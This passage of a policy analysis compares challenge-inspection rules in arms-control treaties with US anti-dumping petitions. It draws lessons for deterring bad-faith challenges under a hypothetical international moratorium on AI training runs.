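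| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to start one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Longest visit without the host's consent | about 8 days, including the wait for access | 130 days, if the Council agrees |
| Penalty for a frivolous request stopped at the vote | none named | costs, loss of filing rights, loss of Council seat |
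| In force | since 1997 | no |

The repayment would be small because the staff would have had only four days to prepare before a rejection. It would not cover anything the accused state spent on its defence. The suspensions matter more, because a government that lost its seat would lose its vote on inspections of its allies and rivals, and a great power might mind that more than a fine.

These penalties also apply only when the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, so an accuser whose request fails with 25 votes faces no penalty for that alone. In the filing condition, this keeps q low for an honest state whose suspicion turns out to be wrong. However, the members who decide what counts as abuse are governments with their own alliances, so an unpopular state with good evidence might still have reason to fear a penalty.

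A moratorium could use a green-light vote in the same way, with no stay until the reviewers approve the challenge. If Norland's challenge needed approval to go forward, Norland would stop filing once its chance of approval fell below about three in four. Sudmark, with its thin margin, would stop at almost any risk of rejection. The vote would therefore help only if members were much more likely to support Sudmark's challenges than Norland's, and they might not be if Norland had more allies.

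### Accusations without requests

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Zanders and colleagues reported that by October 2003 governments had officially accused others of violations and the OPCW had held practice inspections, but nobody had used the procedure. Greengarden still called it "uncharted territory" in 2019. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) observes that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron. Between April 1997 and October 2017, however, inspectors made about 6,600 routine visits to sites that governments had themselves declared.

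Even states that suspected violations have held back from requesting inspections. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, but it never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist whom Greengarden cites, thought Washington might have been unwilling to reveal the intelligence behind its claim. Zanders and colleagues add that intelligence is hard to use as evidence because a government would almost certainly alter it before presenting it, to protect its sources, other states often could not check it, and it can usually support more than one interpretation.

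That explanation fits Syria less well, because so much of the evidence was public. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack on Douma killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about these sites to bomb them. Greengarden argues that it should have, and that thousands of videos from inside Syria would have supported a request without exposing any spy.

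The Council would not have blocked an inspection either. Blocking one required 31 votes, so the support of 11 members was enough to prevent it. Greengarden counts 12 members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes. Russia backed the Syrian government but could not have gathered the 31 votes.

A powerful ally can still make an inspection pointless. Syria might have refused to let the inspectors in, and the OPCW cannot impose sanctions of its own. It can recommend that its members act, or take the matter to the United Nations, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The accuser could therefore win the argument without changing anything. In the filing condition, such an ally lowers w, the value of winning, without affecting the vote.

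The accuser might also have lost the argument in public. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017, and on their most recent visit they found no banned chemicals and nothing that broke the rules. Greengarden doubts that those visits settled much, since Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first one and the inspectors did not see every area. But even finding a stock of chlorine at a research centre would have proved little, because chlorine has many lawful uses. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, worried that if any OPCW team went to Syria and found nothing, Russia could use that to discredit the organisation. Greengarden thinks this was a poor reason to hold back, but a government that had just bombed the site would have been taking a bigger risk than the OPCW, because a clean report would have made the strikes look like a mistake.

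Retaliation is another possible deterrent. Syria could have responded by requesting an inspection of an American or British site. Greengarden suggests that several states should file together so that no single state attracts the reprisal, and he expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. His second point is doubtful because the rule that would have protected an American request would equally have protected a Syrian one, and Syria would have needed only 11 members willing to abstain. An innocent host would lose about a week to the visit and might worry about what the inspectors saw. A great power would find this unpleasant but would have little reason to fear it.

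Governments could also get some answers more easily than through a challenge inspection. The OPCW had set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in 2014, and it sent a team five days after the Douma attack, without any state having to formally accuse Syria under Article IX. The mission concluded that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine had been used as a weapon. It had no mandate to name the culprit, and it studied attacks rather than factories, so it was only a partial substitute for a challenge inspection, though probably enough for governments that mainly wanted to confirm an attack.

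The need to protect sources explains the lack of a request well in Iran's case but poorly in Syria's. For Syria, the easier alternative and the low chance of a useful result seem to explain it better than fear of losing the vote. These explanations are uncertain because governments rarely say why they did not act.

### A penalty nobody has tested

No government has used the procedure in almost thirty years, honestly or abusively, so the lack of abuse doesn't show that the rules against it work. The penalty, a possible share of the inspection bill, is too small for the United States to explain why it didn't file a request over Iran. Something else must have kept at least some governments from filing, and it could have prevented dishonest requests too.

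A penalty can look effective while doing nothing, as Norland's case illustrates. Suppose Norland could obtain only an eight-day inspection in place of its three-month stay, and that Estria's chips stood idle throughout. Norland would gain about 2.7 from the delay and 5 from its slim chance of winning, or 7.7 in all. It would lose 21 from filing and expected retaliation before any penalty, so it would not file whether the penalty were zero, 50 or 5,000. An observer who saw only that Norland never filed could not tell which of these penalties the treaty contained.

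Sudmark's margin would stay at 0.25, since Sudmark gains nothing from delay. But if the request exposed an intelligence source worth even 0.3 to Sudmark, it would stay silent too. The two states would then be silent for different reasons, neither of them the penalty.

No state has been punished for a bad request under the chemical weapons procedure, so drafters cannot claim that its penalty has a record of success. Testing whether penalties deter abuse would require a regime in which states file often enough for reviewers to punish some of them, and then evidence on whether the punished states, or others watching, file fewer bad requests. Drafters can still take ideas from the procedure's design, especially the short deadlines and the absence of a stay, which give a state seeking delay very little to gain.

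Because no government has yet requested a challenge inspection, the first request would be an unusually grave accusation. Zanders and colleagues reported in 2003 that observers were concerned that disuse could weaken the convention. A moratorium on AI training could have the same problem if challenges were rare. Treating every challenge as routine, with dozens of minor queries a year, would make an honest request less dramatic, but it would also make a bad-faith one easier to disguise.

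### Three inspections or seven

A quota limits how many inspections a state can demand, or must accept, in a given period. A state that uses up its requests on harassment has none left when it sees something alarming. Nobody has to establish abuse or judge a state's motives to apply the quota.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a yearly number of inspections while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the only way to settle a doubtful case was to send people to the site. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

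The Soviet Union again offered three inspections in January 1963. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, reported that the United States first demanded 10 to 12, then 10, and finally seven. The two sides never closed the gap of four. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors on the ground.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official history, records that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

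The usefulness of each visit depended on how many tremors looked suspicious. Suppose 100 tremors a year look suspicious, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors who visit the right place always find it. If they choose sites at random, three visits give them a 3 per cent chance of catching the test and seven give them 7 per cent. If better instruments cut the list to ten tremors, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent. The dispute over whether to allow three visits or seven was therefore partly about how good the instruments were. The Soviet government, meanwhile, saw each extra visit as another chance for foreign experts to look around.

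A quota of one training challenge a year would stop Norland from filing repeatedly, but Norland would still make that one challenge and would save it for the run that mattered most to Estria. If Sudmark used its only challenge in March and found better evidence against another run in June, it would have to wait until the following year to challenge that run.

The effect of a quota also depends on whether it limits the requests each state can file or the requests each state must accept. If it limits filing, a rival can ask friendly governments to file in its place. If it limits acceptance, as the MIRI draft does with its cap of 20 inspections a year, a guilty state can ask its friends to use up the total with requests to visit harmless sites. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* has a milder version of this problem, because no state has to accept two inspections at once. A decoy inspection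 requested by a friendly state could in theory occupy the inspectors for months, but the request would first need 30 votes.

One remedy is to give a state its request back if the request turns out to be well founded. Honest states with good evidence would then keep their allowance, while a state that filed weak requests would run out. An honest state whose reasonable suspicion proved wrong would still lose one request, but not money or its seat on a council.

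### A complaint with no price

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia became the first to do so in October 2022, when it alleged that the United States had supported military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, in breach of the convention. The United States and Ukraine denied this, saying that the laboratories did public health work and that American money helped them store dangerous pathogens safely and detect disease outbreaks.

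Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all its 15 members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, and even with nine, any of the three Western opponents could have vetoed it.

Russia faced almost no consequences under the convention for its complaint. No rule required it to repay anyone's costs or barred it from complaining again. The Council's vote settled only that there would be no commission, and the Council did not have to decide whether the complaint was abusive. Western governments regarded the accusation as propaganda for Russia's war in Ukraine, while Russia maintained that its questions had gone unanswered. Whatever its motives, Russia gained a formal debate in a prominent international forum on an accusation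 that was unlikely to be investigated.

The contrast between this penalty-free complaint and the unused chemical weapons procedure does not show that penalties made the difference. Russia was at war, it had an audience to persuade, and complaining to the Security Council did not expose it to inspectors. Even without a penalty, there was only one complaint in the convention's first half-century. The episode does show that a challenger can benefit from publicity alone, which the filing condition does not account for. In a moratorium, a public accusation that a rival's medical model was secretly a weapon might do damage even if reviewers dismissed it in a day. Keeping a challenge confidential until it has passed a first check would remove some of that benefit, although a government could still make the same accusation at a press conference.

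### Inspections without an accuser

Every procedure so far depends on one state being willing to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a future AI treaty to work without such accusations. Their proposal came from a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, where they studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They found that inspectors from international bodies relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by rival states to each other.

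They propose an international organisation with a global network to monitor unusual computing activity, using data from power grids, chip export records, cloud computing usage patterns, and voluntary company reports. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse" because states will not accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

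Sudmark would benefit a great deal from this. It would not have to reveal a source or pay for a dossier, and it would not have to fear Estria's reprisals, because no country would have made an accusation. An automatic trigger also has a rough precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked what left its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither country had to accuse the other before each inspection.

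For Norland the effect is less clear. The proposal would still allow inspections at a state's request, so states could still make bad-faith challenges. A government that could no longer gain by filing a request could try to influence the alarm instead. It could push for a definition of "anomaly" that its rival's data centres would meet more often than its own. If it controlled chip exports, it could report figures that made the rival's declared chip stock look too small for its power use. It could also withhold voluntary data that would explain a false alarm elsewhere.

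The negotiations over the alarm's sensitivity would probably resemble those of 1963. Daley lists the questions a treaty on training runs would have to answer, including how large a hidden run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. Engineers can estimate the error rates, but governments have to decide which errors to accept. A network that checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand checks would produce 52 false alarms a year. Most operators could cope if each alarm led to a visit while training continued, but if each one halted training for a month, the false alarms would cause more idle time than Norland did.

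Rules made in advance would limit manipulation. The parties could fix the formula before they know which runs it will flag, allow changes only at set intervals, and require two independent kinds of data before an alarm counts. A state could then bend the results only by corrupting several sources at once or by winning an argument about the formula years before it benefited. This seems harder than filing a complaint, so the proposal would probably reduce the incentive to manipulate as well as shift it elsewhere. But whether it does depends heavily on how the triggers are calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to later work.

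The proposal is also better at finding hidden runs than at judging approved ones. Everyone already knows about an exempted run, so its power use is surprising only if it exceeds what the state declared. Norland's complaint against Estria concerned the training data, which an electricity meter cannot identify as computer code or protein sequences. The three authors acknowledge that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Settling disputes about what an exempted model is really for would still require someone to request an inspection and someone to examine the data.

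## US anti-dumping petitions and the harm done by an investigation

Challenges are rare in arms control but routine in trade law, where every year American manufacturers accuse foreign competitors of dumping. A firm dumps a product by exporting it for less than it charges at home, or for less than the product costs to make. If dumped imports are hurting an American industry, the US government can impose an extra import duty on them.

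An exporter may keep selling while officials investigate. Even so, imports tend to fall months before the final ruling, and a few industries seem to have filed petitions solely to cause that drop.

### From petition to duty

Two agencies investigate an anti-dumping petition. The Commerce Department decides whether a foreign firm is dumping and calculates the dumping margin, which is the gap between the export price and a fair price. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) decides whether the imports are injuring an American industry. Commerce imposes a duty only if it finds dumping and the USITC finds injury.

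Any producer, union, coalition or trade association in the industry can file an anti-dumping petition if enough of the industry supports it, according to Thomsen (2015), in *Trends in U.S. Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Petition Filings*. In October 2026, for example, the pipe makers Tenaris USA and Vallourec Star joined the steelworkers' union in a petition against seamless pipe from Georgia and India, the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reported. US law requires a petition's backers to account for at least 25 per cent of American production of the good, and for more than half of the production of those who take a position. A petition with 30 per cent of production in favour and 35 per cent against would pass the first test but fail the second.

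The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires all its members to apply the same two tests. Article 5 of its Anti-Dumping Agreement requires a petitioner to supply whatever evidence it can reasonably obtain of dumping, injury and a link between them, and a bare assertion is not enough. Officials must check that evidence before they open a case, and must drop the case as soon as they find the evidence insufficient. They must also drop it if the dumping margin is below 2 per cent or if the accused country supplies less than 3 per cent of imports. The 3 per cent rule does not apply if several such small suppliers together account for more than 7 per cent of imports.

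A US case then passes through five decisions.

| Decision | Agency | Usual deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the petition in order? | Commerce | 20 days after filing | the case ends |
| Preliminary ruling on injury | USITC | 45 days | the case ends |
| Preliminary ruling on dumping | Commerce | 160 days after filing | the case goes on |
| Final ruling on dumping | Commerce | 75 days later | the case ends |
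| Final ruling on injury | USITC | 45 days later | the case ends |

The first ruling to cost anyone money is Commerce's preliminary finding that dumping is likely, which requires importers to post cash or a bond to cover the estimated duty. If both final rulings go against the importers, the duty normally applies to all the goods under investigation imported since the preliminary finding. The whole process takes ten to fourteen months.

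### What an open case does to imports

The investigation effect is the fall in a rival's sales caused by an open investigation, before any final ruling or duty. Staiger and Wolak (1994) estimated its size in *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection*. They matched the dates and results of every US anti-dumping case against a manufactured product from 1980 to 1985 with yearly imports and output in 338 American industries. Only 122 of the 2,028 combinations of industry and year had any petitions.

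A surge in imports can itself prompt a petition, so comparing industries that filed with industries that did not would have been misleading. Staiger and Wolak therefore estimated equations for petitions, imports and domestic output together. Each equation included an unobserved trait of the industry, its general inclination to file, which could also affect its imports and output. They then measured how imports changed with the share of the year that each stage of a case was in force.

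In simplified form, their result for a single category of product was

change in imports = 8.45P − 33.81F − 24.95D

The figures are in millions of 1972 dollars a year. P is the part of the year in which a petition was open, F is the part in which it was open and Commerce had made a preliminary finding of dumping, and D is the part in which a final duty applied. After a preliminary finding, the effects of P and F add together, so imports ran $25.36 million a year below their usual rate, almost the same as the effect of a final duty.

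In a typical case, the preliminary finding comes after five months and the final ruling after twelve. Imports rise a little in the first five months, perhaps because buyers stock up, and then drop sharply. Over the year, the rise adds about $3.5 million in imports and the drop removes about $14.8 million, a net loss of $11.3 million. A duty in force for the whole year would have cut imports by about $25 million. An investigation that ends with no duty therefore does a little under half as much damage as a year of duties. Staiger and Wolak put it at roughly half.

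The main reason is that the final duty also applies to goods imported before it is set. An importer that buys after the preliminary finding doesn't know what the goods will finally cost, and many importers would rather buy elsewhere than take the risk. Staiger and Wolak cite a 1990 New York Times report on sweaters from Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. Commerce announced its preliminary margins just as shops were about to order for the next autumn, and some people in the industry expected the uncertainty alone to send buyers to American suppliers.

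If an exporter does not supply usable data, Commerce may rely on the petitioner's figures instead. Blonigen (2004) found in *Working the System* that this added about 30 percentage points to the dumping margin, and about 64 points if officials judged that the exporter had withheld data on purpose. The average margin in his sample was 43.5 per cent. An innocent exporter must therefore pay for a full defence or risk a large duty.

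A moratorium on AI training could produce a similar effect without any stay. Suppose that Estria may keep training during a review, but the reviewers can order it to delete the finished model if they uphold Norland's challenge. Estria might then slow the run voluntarily rather than spend three more months of computing on a model it could lose. If Norland got 45 per cent of the delay benefit of a full stay, it would gain 13.5 from delay and 5 from its slim chance of winning. Its costs would still be 25.75, so it would not file. But if Norland valued each month of delay twice as highly, its gain would be 32 and it would file, so dropping the stay greatly reduces the incentive to file but does not remove it.

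### How far to trust the estimate

Several economists criticised the study in the discussion published with it. Robert Crandall pointed out that foreign producers often know a petition is coming and may rush goods into the country beforehand, so part of the later fall in imports could be a return to normal. Leonard Waverman objected that the model gave every product the same effect in dollars, when a fall of $25 million would hardly matter to the car industry but would be enormous for raspberries. Robert Litan wanted the equations to include the size of the alleged dumping margin, since importers should fear a large duty more than a small one.

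Michael Katz's main worry, by contrast, was that exporters may raise their prices because they fear a petition. The law then restricts trade even when nobody files, and a study of actual petitions misses that effect entirely.

Staiger and Wolak also had only yearly trade figures, so their month-by-month account depends on comparing cases that were open for different parts of a year, and on the model being right. The drop after a preliminary finding is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The figure of one half is much less certain, and it describes the early 1980s.

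Investigations also reduced trade far less than the duties and settlements that followed some of them. Over the six years, investigations reduced total imports in the 338 industries by 0.26 per cent. Duties and suspension agreements, in which exporters promise to stop dumping in return for an end to the case, reduced them by 4.37 per cent. An investigation lasts about a year, whereas a duty can last much longer.

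### Firms that want the investigation

Staiger and Wolak called a firm an outcome filer if it petitions hoping to win a duty, and a process filer if it petitions for the disruption the investigation causes. Nobody can observe which kind a firm is, so they looked for two patterns in the data.

An outcome filer has a plausible case, and importers react when Commerce confirms it. Imports should therefore rise slightly after the filing and fall after the preliminary finding. A process filer may have a hopeless case, so it needs another way to restrain its competitors. Staiger and Wolak argue that an exporter keeps its prices high while the case is open, for fear that a price cut would help the petitioner prove its case. Imports should then fall from the day of filing.

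Both patterns appeared. For outcome filers, imports rose at a rate of 12.58 on filing and fell by 48.59 after the preliminary finding. For process filers, they fell by 32.58 on filing and hardly changed afterwards. Over a typical year-long case, an outcome filer's competitors lost about $16 million in imports and a process filer's lost about $34 million. On these figures, a process filer gained more from a year of investigation than it would have from a year of duties, which cut its competitors' imports by only about $15 million.

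Outcome filers petitioned when imports had taken a large share of the market and there were other signs of injury. For process filers, only idle factories in the previous two years predicted a petition, which is consistent with filing to prevent a price war during a slump.

Staiger and Wolak estimated that about 3.5 per cent of industries, or roughly ten, were process filers. Steelworks came first, followed by makers of vehicle parts and cars. Staiger and Wolak quote a trade lawyer who told The Economist in 1992 that a struggling steel mill would consider $400,000 well spent on a petition even without a final ruling, because the case would push buyers back to American steel.

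Ten industries are a small share of the 338, but steel companies file far more petitions than anyone else. Blonigen reports that between 1982 and 2000, US Steel alone took part in 245 cases after its first, out of 910 brought by all American industries. If steel really was a process filer, the strategy was behind a large share of all cases.

How often petitions ended in duties is weaker evidence of petitioners' motives than it looks. A petition from an outcome filer was five and a half times as likely to end in a duty as one from the ten most likely process filers, which Staiger and Wolak read as a sign that the second group cared less about duties. But steel companies withdrew many of their petitions in those years, usually after the foreign firms had agreed to raise prices. A steelmaker that got such an agreement didn't need a duty. It may have wanted a lasting remedy as much as any other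 petitioner and got one through the agreement instead.

In a later study, *Differences in the Uses and Effects of Antidumping Law across Import Sources*, Staiger and Wolak (1996) asked whether American firms used different strategies against different countries. They expected process filing against countries that sell most of their exports to the United States and hold a large, steady share of the US market. Canada and Mexico fit that description, and the evidence suggested they were the most likely targets of this strategy. Petitions against Western Europe, Japan and the newly industrialised economies of East Asia looked more like attempts to win duties. An exporter with nowhere else to sell has more to lose from a year of disruption, and the same should be true of a state with only one large training run under way.

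### Petitions that firms withdraw

In the early 1980s, American firms withdrew 42 per cent of the product cases that had passed the preliminary injury ruling. Competitors who agree on prices normally break antitrust law, but US law largely exempts firms petitioning the government, unless the petition is a sham. The economist Thomas Prusa therefore argued that domestic firms can use a petition to threaten foreign rivals and as legal cover for negotiating higher prices with them. The firms can then withdraw the petition, and the outcome may restrict trade as much as if Commerce had imposed a duty.

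Staiger and Wolak found no statistically significant fall in imports after a petition was withdrawn, but this is weaker evidence against Prusa than it sounds. Their central estimate was a fall of $17 million a year, about two-thirds of the effect of a duty, with a standard error of nearly $12 million. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about $40 million to a rise of about $6 million. Their six years of data are therefore consistent with a withdrawn petition doing more harm than a duty or none at all.

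Withdrawals later became uncommon. Thomsen compares Prusa's figure of 38 per cent for 1980 to 1985 with less than 5 per cent for 1993 to 2013. Steel accounted for so many of the early withdrawals that the 38 per cent may reflect that industry's troubles more than a general habit. Still, petitioners in the later period had the same opportunity to sell a withdrawal and seldom took it. This suggests that a treaty that let challengers withdraw would not necessarily lead to many side-bargains of the kind Norland might offer Estria.

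### Why so few firms file

Anti-dumping petitions remain rare, although one would expect them in almost every industry with foreign rivals if an investigation alone can cut a competitor's sales. Thomsen counted 266 petitions between 1993 and 2013, including those against subsidised imports, or fewer than 13 a year. In fiscal year 2019, the USITC received 15 anti-dumping petitions.

The cost helps deter firms from filing petitions they expect to lose. Staiger and Wolak put the legal and administrative cost of a petition at $500,000 or more, and a firm that expects to lose gets only about a year of relief. They doubted that a year's benefit would exceed the cost in most industries.

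However, their own estimates suggest that cost can't be the full explanation. Over a typical investigation, American producers of the product sold about $7 million more than usual, at 1972 prices. If a tenth of that was profit, the petition earned them about $700,000, enough to cover its cost even if no duty was imposed. The estimate is imprecise, and it comes from industries that chose to file and so probably had the most to gain, but it suggests that some other industries could also have made money from a losing case.

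Every American producer gains from an investigation, but only the petitioners pay for the petition. Suppose five equal firms share the $700,000 gain. Each receives $140,000, so none would spend $500,000 alone, but all five would profit if they split the cost. Industries with a few large firms or a strong union can most easily arrange this, and Staiger and Wolak found that highly unionised industries and those with many employees were more likely to be process filers.

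If a petition names only one country, some of the benefit may also go to exporters elsewhere who take over that country's sales, as a third state could take the lead while Norland was delaying Estria. Petitioners respond by naming several countries at once. Between 1993 and 2013 the average petition named 2.35 countries, according to Thomsen, although about half named only one. Since 1984 the USITC has had to add together the imports from all the countries named on the same day when it judges injury, which gives petitioners another reason to name more countries. Some firms may also decide not to file because they fear a foreign rival will file against them in return.

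The fee and the difficulty of sharing it would do little to deter a state like Norland, which keeps most of its gains from delay.

### What the evidentiary threshold stops

The petition must pass two early checks, one on its paperwork and one on injury. The USITC's *Import Injury Investigations Case Statistics* (2010) shows how many of the 1,158 anti-dumping cases between fiscal years 1980 and 2008 ended at each stage. It counts each product and country as a separate case.

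| Stage | Cases that ended there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the preliminary injury ruling | 63 | 5% of all cases |
| At the preliminary injury ruling | 193 | 18% of those rulings |
| Between the preliminary and final injury rulings | 156 | 13% of all cases |
| At the final injury ruling | 241 | 32% of those rulings |

The first row includes petitions that firms withdrew, so Commerce rejected fewer than one case in twenty at the outset. More cases ended at the preliminary injury ruling. In total, 256 cases ended at these two stages and 902, or 78 per cent, continued.

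The USITC can reject even a well-organised petition at an early stage. In 2023 it ended a case against aluminium products from the Dominican Republic because it judged the imports negligible. The industry coalition and the union behind the petition went to court, arguing that the imports had been large enough until the USITC adjusted the data, according to Trade Law Daily's *ITC Unlawfully Adjusted Import Data to Determine Negligibility Petitioners Say* (2023). A numerical minimum for imports can stop a case quickly, but petitioners can dispute how the imports are counted.

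Most petitions pass because the USITC has only 45 days and must rely heavily on what the petitioner tells it. Staiger and Wolak concluded that firms could get an investigation fairly easily whatever the merits of their claim. At the conference where they presented the study, they suggested giving Commerce longer before its own preliminary ruling on dumping. Litan agreed that this would probably help, because Commerce tends to find larger margins when it depends on the petitioner's data than when it can audit the exporter's. A quick first check therefore favours the accuser when the accuser supplies most of the evidence.

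A moratorium with a check of this quality would not stop Norland from filing. If a stay began only after a challenge passed the check, and 78 per cent of challenges passed, Norland would expect to gain 23.4 from delay and 5 from winning, more than its costs of 25.75. Sudmark, with its thin margin, would stop filing if reviewers wrongly rejected even a few honest challenges at the check.

### What practice does for a petitioner

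The low rejection rate may mean that the threshold is too weak to stop anyone, or that it works so well that firms with poor cases never file. Blonigen distinguished between these explanations by comparing first-time petitioners with experienced ones.

He argued that experience could make a petitioner better at arguing its case, so experienced firms should win more often and obtain larger duties. It could also make filing cheaper, so they should file more often and bring weaker cases that were not worth filing before. He found signs of both effects in cases from the 1980s and 1990s.

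| | No earlier petition | Earlier petition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an industry files in a given year | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that a case ends in a duty | 41% | 54% |
| Chance of a suspension agreement | 3% | 7% |

Experienced petitioners also received dumping margins about 12 percentage points lower. Blonigen concluded that they were bringing weaker cases, and winning more of them because they had learned how to argue injury. The results were similar when he excluded the steel industry. He also checked whether the accused exporters had learned to defend themselves, which could have lowered the margins, but the exporters' experience made no measurable difference.

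On this reading, the threshold mainly adds work by requiring a long, technical document, and a firm that has written one can write the next with less effort. It therefore keeps out badly prepared petitioners more reliably than it keeps out weak cases. This is a serious problem for a moratorium, since the state most likely to file repeatedly is a rival that profits from delay. Norland's lawyers would soon know what a successful dossier looks like, while Sudmark might file once in ten years.

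A case with a lower dumping margin can still be valid. An exporter that undercuts the fair price by 30 per cent is dumping, even if another undercuts it by 45. Perhaps newcomers gave up on sound cases with modest margins because the paperwork was too daunting, and experience enabled them to file. In that case, the threshold had been discouraging honest complaints. Blonigen's data fit both explanations. An industry that files often may also have more to complain about, although he controlled for differences between industries that stayed constant over time.

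Either way, drafters should worry about the gap between expert and new challengers. The treaty's staff could narrow it by helping a new challenger prepare its request, much as the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate helps a state complete an imperfect request. That would lower c for Sudmark but do little for Norland, which needs no help.

### Paying firms to support a petition

Congress made petitions more attractive in October 2000 by passing the Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act, usually called the Byrd Amendment. The law gave the money from anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties to the American producers that had supported the petition, and nothing to those that had opposed it or stayed silent. The WTO ruled against the law in 2003, and Congress repealed it in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, although payments continued from duties on goods that entered the country before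 October 2007.

The payment rewarded successful petitions rather than penalising failed ones. It raised w, the value of winning, but left v, the value of delay, unchanged, because a case that ended without a duty produced no money to share. It should therefore have attracted firms that expected to win. It also gave each producer a private reason to join, which eased the problem of who pays. But it weakened the 25 per cent test of industry support, because a firm that didn't care about the imports might still declare support to qualify for a payment. A petition could therefore pass the test without showing that the industry felt injured.

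American firms filed 190 anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases in the five fiscal years before the law and 247 in the next five, a rise of 30 per cent, according to the USITC. The first year accounted for all of the increase, with 116 cases. The other four averaged about 33 a year, below the average of 38 before the law. Filings had dropped to 12 by fiscal 2005, before Congress repealed the law.

The first-year surge has other likely causes. In 2001 the American economy was weak and the dollar was strong, and Blonigen found that slow industry growth and a strong dollar both lead to more petitions. The number of petitions, as opposed to cases, also looks ordinary. In the period Thomsen studied, the busiest years were 1993, 1994, 1999, 2001 and 2003, with 19 to 21 petitions each. Three of those years came before the law, so the payments did not push petitions above earlier peaks. The payments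 may have persuaded firms to name more countries or to sign petitions that others were already preparing.

These totals don't show how many petitions firms would have filed without the law, so it could have had a modest effect. Still, a direct cash reward for winning did not produce an obvious and lasting surge in petitions, so drafters should be cautious about assuming that a modest penalty for losing would cause a visible drop.

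A support test could still be useful in a moratorium. If every challenge needed signatures from several states, Norland would have to persuade others that its accusation was worth making. But the Byrd Amendment shows that signatures stop being a measure of belief once the signatories can expect a share of the proceeds. Norland could offer its allies trade favours for their signatures, which would be harder to forbid by treaty than a payment written into law.

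### The case for the petitioners

Most firms that file seem to have a real grievance. Staiger and Wolak classed more than 96 per cent of industries as outcome filers, which petitioned when imports were taking their customers. Across their full sample, an industry in which the import share was 1 per cent higher filed about 0.4 per cent more petitions, and a healthier industry, using 1 per cent more of its capacity, filed about 1 per cent fewer.

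Petitioners also win fairly often. From 1954 to 1979, the USITC found injury in 45 per cent of the 223 cases it investigated, according to its centennial history. From 1980 to 2008, it found injury in 54 per cent of the anti-dumping cases it decided, although firms were now filing about 40 petitions a year. If the easier procedure had mainly attracted hopeless petitions, the success rate should have fallen.

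Litan did not accept that winning a petition proved its merit, because he thought the law was full of economic nonsense. For example, when Commerce could not use an exporter's home prices, it compared the American price with the exporter's average cost plus 18 per cent, a mark-up that many American firms could not achieve in a bad year. He also thought the USITC tended to find injury whenever an industry was doing badly, whether or not dumping was the cause. If he was right, a depressed industry has a good chance of winning against an innocent exporter, and the rising success rate may reflect rules that favour petitioners.

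This criticism of the law is persuasive, but it does not show that the petitioners are dishonest. Losing a mill injures a steel town whatever the cause, and its firms can hardly be blamed for using the test that Congress wrote. A wrongful investigation can result from either a petitioner's bad faith or flawed rules, and a penalty for abuse would address only the bad faith.

A petitioner can lose even when it had grounds for complaint. In the USITC's *High Purity Dissolving Pulp From Brazil and Norway*, Commerce had already found that exporters in both countries were selling at less than fair value, and that Brazil was subsidising its producers. The USITC then ruled that the imports did not injure American industry, and the case ended without a duty. A rule that made every loser pay would have penalised these petitioners even though their accusation was largely true.

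## Retaliation between states in anti-dumping cases

An American steelmaker that accuses Canadian mills of dumping may also sell steel in Canada, where those mills can accuse it in return. In June 1992, US investigators opened cases against Canadian steel. Canada opened cases against American steel that autumn and again in 1993, apparently in response.

In anti-dumping petitions, American firms seem to avoid naming countries that can retaliate. But retaliation has also helped spread the use of anti-dumping cases from a handful of governments to dozens.

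### Whom American firms leave out

In *Antidumping and retaliation threats*, Blonigen and Bown (2003) studied US anti-dumping petitions against manufactured goods from 1980 to 1998. For each petition, they listed every country that the petitioners could have accused because it supplied at least 3 per cent of US imports of the product. Petitioners named 638 of the 2,015 entries on the list and left out the other 1,377.

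A petitioning firm and the US government face different threats. The firm fears an anti-dumping case against its own exports, which is possible only if it sells to the accused country and that country has an anti-dumping law. Blonigen and Bown therefore measured the share of the American industry's exports that went to each country, and counted it only if the country had such a law.

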